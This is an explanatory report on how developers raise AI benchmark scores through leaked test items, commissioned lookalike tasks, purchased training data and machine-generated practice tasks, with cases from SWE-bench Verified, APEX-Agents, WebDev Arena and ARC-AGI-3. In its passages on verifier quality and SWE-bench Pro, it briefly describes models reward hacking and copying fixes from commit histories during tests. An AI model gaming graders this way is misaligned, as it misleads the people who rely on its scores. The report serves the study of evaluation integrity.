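# How developers raise benchmark scores with commissioned and generated training data

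## What a benchmark score means and what training data can do to it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Each task, or test item, has an answer key or a grader, such as a program that runs the model's code and checks the result. Before the test, the model learns from a training set, a much larger collection of text, code and worked tasks. Developers announce benchmark scores with most new models. They can raise those scores without training on any test items by paying people to write, grade or play similar tasks, or by generating such tasks by machine. Optimising a model toward a benchmark in this way is informally called benchmaxxing.

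People use benchmark scores mainly to predict how a model will do on other tasks. A coding benchmark might use old bugs in other people's software, but a bank choosing a coding assistant wants to know how it will do on the bank's own code, which no public benchmark contains. The benchmark's items stand in for a wider class of tasks, and the share the model gets right is an estimate of the share it would get right across the class. That estimate is misleading if the model has met the items, or very similar ones, far more often than it has met the rest of the class, much as an election poll is misleading if the pollster talks mostly to one party's members.

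*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts this in symbols. The model's expected success rate is s_B on the benchmark's kind of item and s_0 on an idealised set of tasks that is as free of contamination as possible. The gap, Δ = s_B − s_0, is the part of the score that a careful buyer should discount. For a score of 80% on 500 items, random sampling of the items gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Adding more items of the same kind would shrink that error but not change Δ. Contamination covers any way in which training data creates such a gap, so that the score no longer measures how well the model does on unfamiliar tasks.

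Benchmark scores influence important decisions about AI. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces part of a long slump in AI funding to a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark, and the revival to a 2012 image-classification benchmark. Song and colleagues note that scores now inform procurement, investment and governance decisions. Developers also use them to choose training recipes, and OpenAI uses them to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. A wrong score there can distort the decision about whether to release a model.

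### From the exact item to general practice

Suppose a benchmark of school arithmetic includes this question: "A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 59 of them. How many rolls are left?" If a model gives the correct answer, 25, how strong that is as evidence of arithmetic ability depends on what was in its training data.

| In the training set | Example | What the right answer then shows |
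|---|---|---|
| The exact item | The baker problem word for word, with its answer | Perhaps only that the model can reproduce "25" |
| A paraphrase | "A bakery made seven trays of a dozen rolls. Customers have bought 59. What remains?" (25) | Perhaps only that reproduction survives a change of wording |
| A new problem from the same template | "A florist ties 9 bunches of 15 tulips and sells 48. How many tulips are left?" (87) | The model can multiply and then subtract when a problem has this shape |
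| General practice in the subject | Textbook chapters on arithmetic, with problems about speeds, fences and change | The model can choose the right operations for a problem of a new shape |

The florist problem is the difficult case. Memorising "87" doesn't help a model with the baker problem, so a model that improves on the baker problem must have learned some real arithmetic, though it may be very narrow. Training examples like the florist problem, which share a benchmark's format, subject and grading but are not its test items, are lookalike data.

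The rows of the table also overlap. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantic duplicate as a training example that has the same logical core as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item. The bakery paraphrase clearly fits this definition, and the florist problem arguably does too, since the same two steps solve it and the test item.

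The amount of training data matters as well as its kind. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) offers a thought experiment with GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may still have to reason through a fourth. After ten thousand, it can sometimes answer the next one by completing a familiar pattern. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but it explains why a purchased set of ten thousand such problems might be a concern when a single one in a textbook is not.

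### How the answers to SWE-bench Verified reached training data

Leakage is the form of contamination in which test items, or close copies of them, enter the training data. It can be deliberate or accidental. The best-documented accidental case involves the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each item starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each issue has a pull request, a change submitted by a programmer to resolve it, which includes the solution and a set of tests. Some of the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model is given the issue text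 and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these items, with three engineers per item, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The solutions were public before the benchmark existed. Once a project accepts a fix, later copies of its code contain it, release notes describe it, and programmers discuss it online. AI developers train on open-source code because it makes models better at programming, and anyone who collects a project's code after the fix also collects the solution.

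In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* set out evidence that this had happened. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has hidden tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly call for. The model mentioned the parameter anyway in its written reasoning, and placed it at about the right version of Django.

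OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every item: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the fix and the tests and had up to 15 turns to draw out details, while a judge model rated how much item-specific information the responses revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix, or word-for-word details of the problem statement, for some items. Gemini produced the text of the task and the corrected line of code when given only an item's identification number. A model is very unlikely to guess such details, so the evidence of exposure is very strong. The evidence on the size of the effect is weaker, because OpenAI published examples but no estimate of how many points the exposure had added to any model's score.

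Flawed items made the leakage problem worse. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. One item's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a competent programmer who picks a different name fails, while a model that has seen the original fix can pass. About 82 items were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. With scores this close to the limit, exposure to the benchmark was one of the few remaining ways to gain points. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same.

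The chip maker NVIDIA still listed a score of 71.1% on the old benchmark for its own model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), next to the scores of six other models. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the record of past changes. These solutions leaked during the test rather than during training, but both kinds of leak can happen because the benchmark's makers took their tasks from work whose answers already existed.

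### How targeted data differs from an accidental leak

Targeted data acquisition means buying, commissioning or generating training data because it resembles a known benchmark. Its effect on a score can look much like that of a leak, but it differs in almost every other way, starting with what enters training. In the arithmetic example, a leak adds the baker problem to the training set, while targeted acquisition adds ten thousand florist problems. For a benchmark like SWE-bench, targeted acquisition would add new bug reports from other projects, each with its own hidden tests in the same format.

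Somebody also has to decide to order lookalike problems. A web crawler can pick up the baker problem without anyone noticing, whereas an order for florist problems has a customer, a specification and a budget. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out a middle ground in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures through extensive trials that they scored on benchmarks. This method favours whatever data raises the scores, and some of that data may well resemble the tests even if nobody ordered lookalikes.

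A model trained on a leaked test item can reproduce it. Gemini's recitation of a Django fix is an example, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models (models that have not yet had their final training as assistants) write out whole test items absent from their input. Lookalike data doesn't leave this kind of evidence, because a model that recites a lookalike, such as a florist problem, is reciting something that isn't in the benchmark. Outsiders have to rely on a pattern in the scores instead, typically a high result on the known items and a lower one on altered versions. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because a leak can produce the same pattern.

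Developers usually address leakage by filtering copies of test items out of the training data, which they call decontamination. A filter that looks for 13 shared words in a row, the rule OpenAI used for GPT-3, would find an exact copy of the baker problem but miss the bakery paraphrase. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on semantic duplicates they had found in the training data of Olmo 3, a model with openly available data, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Exact copies can also remain after filtering. The same researchers found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets, although the Olmo team had filtered its data. The team, which had reported ZebraLogic scores, has since corrected the error.

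Even the better filters miss some contamination. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares each training sample with the questions of 30 benchmarks, by both wording and meaning, and a language model then judges the closest pairs. It classifies direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods as contamination, and overlap of style alone as benign. NVIDIA tested this judge on more than 10,000 disguised versions of items from two benchmarks, mixed with a similar number of unrelated tasks from the same domains. It caught 87.5% of the disguised items from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged one unrelated task.

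This is a good result for a filter against leakage. It also means that the filter keeps almost all new tasks in a benchmark's own subject, as NVIDIA designed it to. A strict judge might reject the florist problem as a leaked method, but the problem would probably pass, along with the other 9,999. A developer who removed every task that resembles a benchmark would also remove most of what teaches a model arithmetic or programming.

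So remedies for lookalike data have to change the test or the way models are compared. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, builds private test sets that deliberately differ from its public examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same amount of training on the task before comparing them. This can make a ranking fairer, but it requires further training of each model, and the resulting score is still not a good estimate of performance on tasks that no model has been trained for.

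### Where to draw the line

Two published classifications try to sort these practices, and they cut in different places. The one in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* depends on whether test items entered training:

- *Benchmarking* is evaluation on test items that were not in the model's training data, whether or not those items are public. The sign of it is that scores hold up on fresh or altered versions of the test.
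- *Benchmaxxing* is optimisation toward the benchmark without its test items: generating similar examples, tuning the model to the answer format, or guessing what the grader rewards. High scores then fail to carry over to altered or newly written versions.
- *Benchleaking* means that questions, reference answers or hidden tests entered the training data. The sign is exact reproduction of test items that were absent from the model's input.

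The florist problems fall under benchmaxxing and the baker problem under benchleaking. The bakery paraphrase doesn't clearly fit either category, since it is neither quite the test item nor quite a new example. The classification also identifies a practice by its result, which is a problem when training on lookalike problems improves the underlying skill. A developer might buy ten thousand florist problems and produce a model that is better at arithmetic. Its scores would hold on fresh items, so the diagnostic test would count this as plain benchmarking.

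The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. It distinguishes two kinds of overfitting by how widely the preparation helps. *Task-specific overfitting* occurs when someone builds a system with knowledge of particular public games and then evaluates it on those same games. To show how little a score on the public games can mean, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. *Domain-specific overfitting* occurs when someone prepares a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training it on many synthetic "lookalike environments" or by writing strategies into the harness, the software that surrounds a model and feeds it the task. The foundation's official leaderboard tries to discount both kinds.

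ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how a system handles a problem nobody prepared it for, so any preparation spoils the measurement. Most benchmarks could not use a standard this strict. A bookkeeping test, for example, remains valid for a model that has practised bookkeeping.

Researchers disagree about whether lookalike data counts as contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task, their term for using knowledge of an evaluation during training, "is not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal part of the sport. Spiesberger and colleagues disagree, at least about semantic duplicates. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination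 because the training examples match test items in content but not in wording. In their experiments, this training raised scores on other items of the same benchmark but mostly not on related benchmarks, a pattern they call shallow generalisation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* treats exposure to a benchmark's own practice examples as milder contamination than exposure to its test items.

Both camps hold that the practice distorts what readers take from a score, so they disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. The Olympic comparison fits scores used to rank models better than scores used to predict performance on other tasks. A medal in Mexico City rewards the fastest runner there, and nobody uses it to choose a runner for sea level. People do use benchmark scores to choose models for tasks outside the benchmark. Whether lookalike training is a fault therefore depends mostly on how far its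 gains carry over to other tasks, which experiments can measure.

Intent is much harder to establish. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models were trained, "either incidentally or intentionally" (*ARC-AGI-3*), on dense collections of tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name. This is good evidence that ARC tasks were well represented in training, but it cannot show whether someone at Google generated tasks to raise the score or the training data happened to include the public examples, which had been online for years. An order for ten thousand florist problems is just as ambiguous, because a developer could place it either to raise a benchmark score or to build a model that can do a shop's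 accounts.

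## Paying people to write, grade or play tasks like the test's

To commission tasks that resemble a benchmark's, someone at the developer, or at a company it hires, studies the benchmark's public items, works out what they have in common, and writes instructions so that other people can produce more like them. Barber and Denain give the best general account of this trade in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They interviewed 18 people at leading AI companies, newer rivals and start-ups that sell training tasks. Most of what the interviewees described applies to any training task, whether or not a benchmark inspired it. Their account is good evidence of how a developer could prepare for a particular test, but weak evidence of how often developers do so.

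Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks for AI developers, has published an account of the full process for APEX-Agents, a benchmark it runs. APEX-Agents tests office work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes how Mercor supplied 874 tasks similar to the benchmark's and a partner firm, Applied Compute, trained an openly available model on them.

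### From public items to a specification

Anyone can download the 480 APEX-Agents tasks, along with their files and the software that runs them. These materials show which programs the benchmark covers, how long the tasks are, what form an answer takes and what earns marks. SWE-bench is just as openly available.

The specification turns these observations into instructions. Many orders now call for a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated workspace in which a model learns by trial and reward. Barber and Denain distinguish the environment from the tasks inside it. The environment consists of the actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files and programs those actions affect. A task is a prompt plus a verifier, a program or rubric that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For a SWE-bench-style order, the environment is a copy of a software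 project at a chosen point in its history, and the verifier runs the project's tests. For a benchmark of office work, the environment might be an imitation of Excel. A task might be to build a table of revenue by region, with a verifier that compares the result with a reference answer.

The cost depends partly on the environment. An imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, so a buyer can pay for it once and keep adding tasks. Coding environments more often have only one task each, because a fresh copy of a project is fairly cheap to set up.

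The specification also determines how closely the new tasks resemble the test. Mercor groups its tasks into "worlds", each a scenario with its own documents and applications. The 874 training tasks come from 50 worlds, and neither the tasks nor the worlds appear in APEX-Agents, so the tasks are lookalike data rather than a leak. But the same company produced both the training tasks and the benchmark, for the same three professions and with the same style of grading.

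### Writing and checking the tasks

Mercor's benchmark writers were managers, vice presidents and managing directors with at least ten years' experience at leading firms. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that subject knowledge and prompting skill matter more for writing tasks than machine-learning skills. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies thought the best people for the job were probably those who create benchmarks that get used. If so, training tasks and benchmarks both depend on the same small group of people.

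One example of what these experts contribute is a Mercor world in which a corporate lawyer has to check whether a company's payouts to its shareholders comply with US tax law. The company is an S corporation, which must pay its owners in proportion to their shares. The files include the shareholder agreements, a schedule of payments and the relevant part of the tax code. Before training, the model wrote a professional-looking memo saying that the company had substantially complied. It had treated the payments as proportional to ownership without checking, and missed that one shareholder had received too much in 2022 and 2024.

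Someone who knows the law has to design the discrepancy, hide it in plausible documents, and write both the correct analysis and a rubric. The rubric might give one mark for concluding that the company is out of compliance, another for identifying the overpaid shareholder and a third for citing the right rule. Separate marks let a grader distinguish a partly correct memo from an entirely wrong one.

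Experts can also record complete solutions step by step. A developer can use these for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples. According to Barber and Denain, this method needs only one good solution, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reliable verifier and several attempts of differing quality. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore the practical choice when a good answer is easy to produce but hard to grade automatically. One founder said that developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer it because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run.

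Before anyone trains a model on the tasks, somebody has to check that it can't get full marks without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The interviewees consistently named protection against reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. In a coding task, for example, a carelessly prepared copy of a project may still contain its later history, where a model can look up the fix. One founder said that getting a verifier right takes many rounds of testing.

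Buyers need to check the contractors too. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain that it is hard to motivate contractors and to make sure they don't simply have a language model write the tasks. A buyer who misses this pays expert rates for machine-written text. One start-up founder said that experts are not that hard to find but are hard to manage, and that the main bottleneck in the business is keeping quality up while scaling.

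A task must also be the right difficulty for the model being trained. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. In the simplest version, the credit for an attempt is its reward minus the average reward for that task. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the average is about 0.016, so the success gets a credit of 0.984 and each failure gets −0.016. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

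Several interviewees therefore wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has about a 73% chance of producing at least one success in 64 attempts. At 0.2%, the chance is only about 12%, and most of the computing time spent on the task would be wasted. A pass rate of zero might also mean that the task is impossible. One founder dealt with this by having a second expert solve the task without seeing the answer. As the model improves, tasks it used to fail become useful and easy ones stop being worth using. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

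Unlike textbook exercises, purchased tasks tuned this way are just beyond what the buyer's own model can do and follow the benchmark's format.

### Training, re-scoring and ordering more

Applied Compute first ran several models on APEX-Agents to see where learning was possible. It chose GLM 4.6, an openly available model with 355 billion parameters, which passed 3.8% of the benchmark's tasks on the first attempt. The firm trained the model in one pass through Mercor's training tasks, without filtering them or changing the rubrics. It held out two worlds from each profession to detect overfitting, or improvement limited to the training examples. After training, the model's benchmark score had nearly doubled from a low starting point.

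A single score is little help in deciding which tasks to order next, so Applied Compute also examined the model's individual attempts to tell real improvement from changes such as refusing a task or stopping too early. It tested some fixes by retraining on the same data, which showed when the problem was the training set-up rather than a shortage of tasks. Foody and colleagues say that the results let Mercor direct its experts toward specific weaknesses instead of expanding every part of the dataset equally. For example, if a model could read tax documents but rarely checked the figures in them, the next order could contain more cases where the figures disagree.

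This feedback makes commissioned data more efficient but the benchmark a less independent check. If a developer orders tasks in ten rounds and uses the benchmark each time to decide what to buy, information about the test items shapes the training data, even if no item enters it. Reserved worlds reduce this problem if the developer uses them for its decisions and runs the real benchmark only at the end. Foody and colleagues reserved such worlds, but they also plotted the APEX score over the course of training, so they could have used it as a guide.

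A company that simply wanted a good legal assistant would go through the same rounds of ordering data and training on it, but it would judge success by its customers' work rather than a public test.

### The xAI contractors and WebDev Arena

The best-known case in which reporters learned which benchmark was the target involves xAI, which develops the Grok models. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on contractor projects meant to improve Grok's position on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for building websites. The contractors worked through Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, and reportedly aimed to beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The certification company AI CERTs writes in a secondhand account that Outlier "allegedly supplied curated prompts that mirrored WebDev arena tasks".

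WebDev Arena ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor asks for a website or small application, two anonymous models each build one, and the visitor votes for the better result. The leaderboard converts these votes into ratings, and a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of direct comparisons. A small change in how often people prefer a model's work can therefore change its rank.

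Paid graders suit this kind of benchmark well because they can stand in for the voters. Usually, a contractor enters a request like those on the leaderboard, compares two results and records which is better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the main model to produce work that the reward model rates highly. If voters care more about attractive pages than reliable code, graders who judge as voters do will pass that preference on to the main model. Contractors can also correct the code themselves, which gives the developer examples for the model to imitate.

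If the reporting is right, it is better evidence of intent than any pattern of scores, because it concerns the instructions for the work, while scores show only the work's possible effects. It does not show that the project's data went into a released version of Grok, or that Grok's rank rose as a result. A prompt that mirrors the leaderboard's tasks is also not a leaked test item. The AI CERTs account is hedged and secondhand, so its details deserve less confidence than Mercor's description of its own experiment.

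Critics called the project "hillclimbing", meaning raising a chosen measure step by step, and warned that it could overfit models to public tests. The chief executive of LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. That is true, and Barber and Denain's interviews support it, but the critics were objecting to the use of a public leaderboard as the target. Readers who take a high rank as a sign of general coding ability would want to know that the developer had paid people to help achieve it.

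### What sellers offer and what buyers pay

Data companies advertise similar work. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* is a catalogue of ready-made training data, tests and RL environments. It includes Toolathlon, which shares its name with a public benchmark of tool use, and GDPval-Verified, whose name resembles that of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. GDPval-Verified contains long tasks from 30 domains, each with a reference answer written by an expert. Surge AI describes its software-engineering tasks as compatible with SWE-bench "out of the box", and promotes the catalogue with "published gains on public benchmarks".

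Turing's *Expand model capabilities with expert data packs* offers coding tasks modelled on SWE-bench and promises data "built for post-training improvement, not just evaluation". It also lists "Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) hillclimbs", named after a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. Turing places these among its evaluation tools, which it says help to find weaknesses and verify improvements, although the word "hillclimbs" suggests a product for raising scores on the exam. The listing doesn't make clear whether a buyer gets practice questions, a way of measuring progress, or both.

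Sellers may name a benchmark in their catalogues for innocent reasons. Engineers already have software that runs SWE-bench tasks, so a compatible format saves them work, and a familiar name describes a product quickly. Still, sellers evidently expect customers to care about benchmark gains. Barber and Denain also mention that Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of RL environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

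Surge AI goes furthest in tying payment to results. Developers in its Trusted Program can train on a full dataset, evaluate the model, and pay only if the data "moves the metrics that matter". The developer could choose a private measure of its customers' satisfaction or a public benchmark. Either way, Surge has a reason to supply the data that most reliably improves the chosen metric. If that metric is a benchmark score, the data will probably closely resemble the benchmark.

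Most of the available prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews, supplemented by other firms' estimates that they cite:

| What the buyer pays for | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000; rarely, about $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| An imitation of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality imitation of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
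| A contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Roughly four to five times the non-exclusive price |

At market prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, a set of 874 tasks like Mercor's would cost about $175,000 to $1.75 million. This is an illustrative estimate, not what Mercor charged. Ten thousand tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. These sums are large for a university laboratory but small for a leading developer. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare that figure with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

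Computing costs also explain why buyers will pay for quality. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. Saving $500 on a task makes little sense if a poor verifier wastes that $2,400.

Two founders independently said that an exclusive set costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. One plausible reason is that the seller gives up several other sales. The terms of sale also affect comparisons between models. If five developers buy the same non-exclusive set, all their scores may rise with little change in their ranking, even though each score overstates performance elsewhere. An exclusive set could put one developer ahead of rivals with equally capable models.

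Neither type of contract is likely to become public. Developers increasingly build environments themselves, partly to avoid the sellers' margins and to keep their training priorities confidential. Sellers often don't know how customers use their products. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing worked examples. Even a complete list of sales would therefore not show what a particular model was trained on.

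### When the seller also runs the benchmark

Mercor knows more than most sellers about the test its tasks resemble because it owns the test. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks models from leading developers and includes an invitation to work with the company. In late 2026, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 led the APEX-Agents table with 75.5%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly five points, which is larger than the two-point gap between the models.

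Mercor's position resembles that of an examination board that sells preparation courses. The board's courses may teach students a great deal, but it earns money when candidates worry about their results, and it can design lessons using knowledge of the exam that no competing tutor has. A benchmark on which models do badly also works as an advertisement for training data in the same subject. Foody and colleagues end their account of the experiment by predicting that more data, which Mercor sells, will bring further gains.

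Mercor published the benchmark's tasks and the software for running them, so other people can repeat an evaluation. It also says that no training task or world appears in the benchmark. These measures address leakage and scoring errors, but they cannot show whether the leading models trained on similar tasks, from Mercor or anyone else. There is no public evidence that the developers at the top of the table bought such tasks to improve their APEX scores, and their models may do well because they are good at office work.

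Disclosure would help more than a promise that the training and test sets don't overlap. A benchmark operator could mark each model whose developer bought training data in the same subject, and state whether the same experts wrote both sets. It could also have an independent group write a small second test from the same description. If a customer's model did much better on the operator's test than on the second one, readers would have reason to discount the higher score.

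Other sellers face a similar conflict. Surge AI says that the same experts build its training data and its tests, and Turing offers public and private benchmarks alongside its data packs. A good training task and a good test item need much the same things (a clear prompt, a sound verifier and an expert's answer), so a company that has learned to make one can easily sell the other.

### Playthroughs and the cost of exploring

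For a benchmark made of games, a developer can pay people to play. Each recorded playthrough contains the player's actions and what was on the screen at each turn. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning to train a model to predict the player's next action from the screens so far.

OpenAI used the method on a large scale in 2022, in a project called Video PreTraining. It paid contractors to play the building game Minecraft while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer a player's actions from video. It then used that model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and trained a second model to imitate the players. After further training by reinforcement learning, the second model could make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and thousands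 of actions. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage made almost no progress, because random actions hardly ever lead to a pickaxe. The project showed that recordings of people playing can replace a lot of exploration, although OpenAI was not preparing for a benchmark with hidden rules.

In ARC-AGI-3, exploration is much of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. A player has to spend actions finding out what the keys do and how to win, and the scoring rule penalises every extra one. As *ARC-AGI-3* defines it, the score for a completed level is

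S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. The baseline is the action count of a middle-ranking player among those who completed the level, all of whom were seeing the game for the first time. Suppose h is 20:

| What the agent does | Actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| Wanders until it reaches the limit of five times the baseline, and wins on the last move | 100 | 4% |
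| Explores for 20 actions, then wins in 20 | 40 | 25% |
| Knows the mechanics and wins in 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Knows the mechanics and finds a shorter route | 16 | 132% |

The agents in the second and third rows carry out a solution equally well and differ only in that one had to discover the rules. That agent took twice as many actions and, because the ratio is squared, received a quarter of the score. In the last row, the ratio of 1.25 is capped at 1.15, which the formula squares to give about 132%. The paper's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, which would be right if the cap applied after the squaring. The discrepancy has little effect on a complete game, because a separate cap limits the game's score to 100%.

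The human baseline also includes exploration. If a typical newcomer spent eight of those 20 actions learning what the keys did, an agent already trained on the controls could win in 12. Prior training can therefore make an agent look more efficient than people when it has only skipped the exploration they had to do.

How much this helps depends on the level, because later levels carry more weight. In the paper's example of a five-level game, the weights run from one to five. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the first level, and matches it on the rest, scores 95% for the game. It scores 75% if it takes twice as many only on the fifth level, and 25% if it does so on every level. A recording that reveals a rule introduced late in the game is therefore more valuable than one that shows what the arrow keys do.

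### Free recordings of the public games

A developer can get some playthroughs without commissioning them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* released 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the benchmark's 25 public games. They come from a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game and no instructions. Difficulty varied widely, from a game that all ten players completed to one that only two of 14 did.

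The recordings let researchers study how people learn unfamiliar rules, but they also contain the solutions. The games always respond the same way to the same moves, so a program can win by repeating a successful player's actions without any input from the screen. The ARC Prize Foundation's replay program reaches its 100% this way. At least one recording of each level must be as short as the baseline, because the baseline is itself a player's action count.

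Written rules can have a similar effect. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals the first agent had written. The manuals gave the second agent the games' mechanics as text while it played, rather than through training. This is information that a first-time player lacks, though how many points it added depends on what the model would have scored without the manuals.

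Neither result is strong evidence of performance on new games. A recording of one puzzle shows how to solve that puzzle, but it can teach only general habits for a different one, such as testing each key once or noticing which objects move together. Those habits may be useful. A developer would keep the players' early mistakes in the recordings to teach these habits, but cut the mistakes to teach the solution. The foundation's private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, which limits the value of solutions to the public games.

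### No documented commissions for ARC-AGI-3

Scores on the private games have risen quickly since the benchmark's release in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for a new OpenAI model, which used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. An increase this large raises the question of whether developers paid people to play the public games or build similar ones.

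There appears to be no public report that any developer has paid people to write, grade or play tasks like those in ARC-AGI-3. Companies do sell material that a developer could use for this. Gamelab, for instance, offers game environments, from simple puzzles to games with hidden information, that connect to data from human players.

The scores alone don't settle the question. The two Astra results came from different harnesses. One let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, while the other also preserved its internal reasoning between turns. Since the model's training was the same or nearly the same, most of the 37-point gap must come from how it could use its memory during the test. The March scores came from an even more basic set-up, so comparisons over time are less direct. ARC Prize also observed the model turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and planning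 in its own shorthand. This behaviour fits a model that has learned to explore in general, but practice on thousands of games like the test's might also produce it.

If a developer wanted such practice, hiring players would be the cheap part. ARC Prize paid participants about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. At nine games per session, the figure in its Astra report, a playthrough costs about $14, or $19 if the player wins. Player payments for all 342 public recordings would have totaled roughly $6,000. Inventing the games is harder. ARC Prize set up its own studio to do it, where developers each worked on three or four games at once, and found that thinking of new ideas was often more difficult than programming them.

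## Generating practice tasks by machine

When a program can check the answers, developers can avoid much of the cost of commissioning tasks by generating them by machine. They can have a language model write practice tasks and solve them, then train it on its correct answers, without anyone reading each result.

*ARC-AGI-3* outlines the method, which has six steps:

1. Show a model some sample tasks from the benchmark's public set.
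2. Have it generate many new tasks of the same kind.
3. Have it attempt each new task several times and write out its reasoning.
4. Run a verifier on every answer, and keep only the attempts that pass.
5. Train the model on the reasoning in those attempts.
6. Go back to step 2 with the improved model.

For school arithmetic, a developer might give a model ten word problems and have it write ten thousand more. If one asks how many tulips a florist has left, a program calculates the answer, 87, and the developer keeps the solutions that reach it. The model then trains on the whole of each solution, including the order of steps, such as multiplying before subtracting.

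The best public examples involve ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's two earlier benchmarks. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right.

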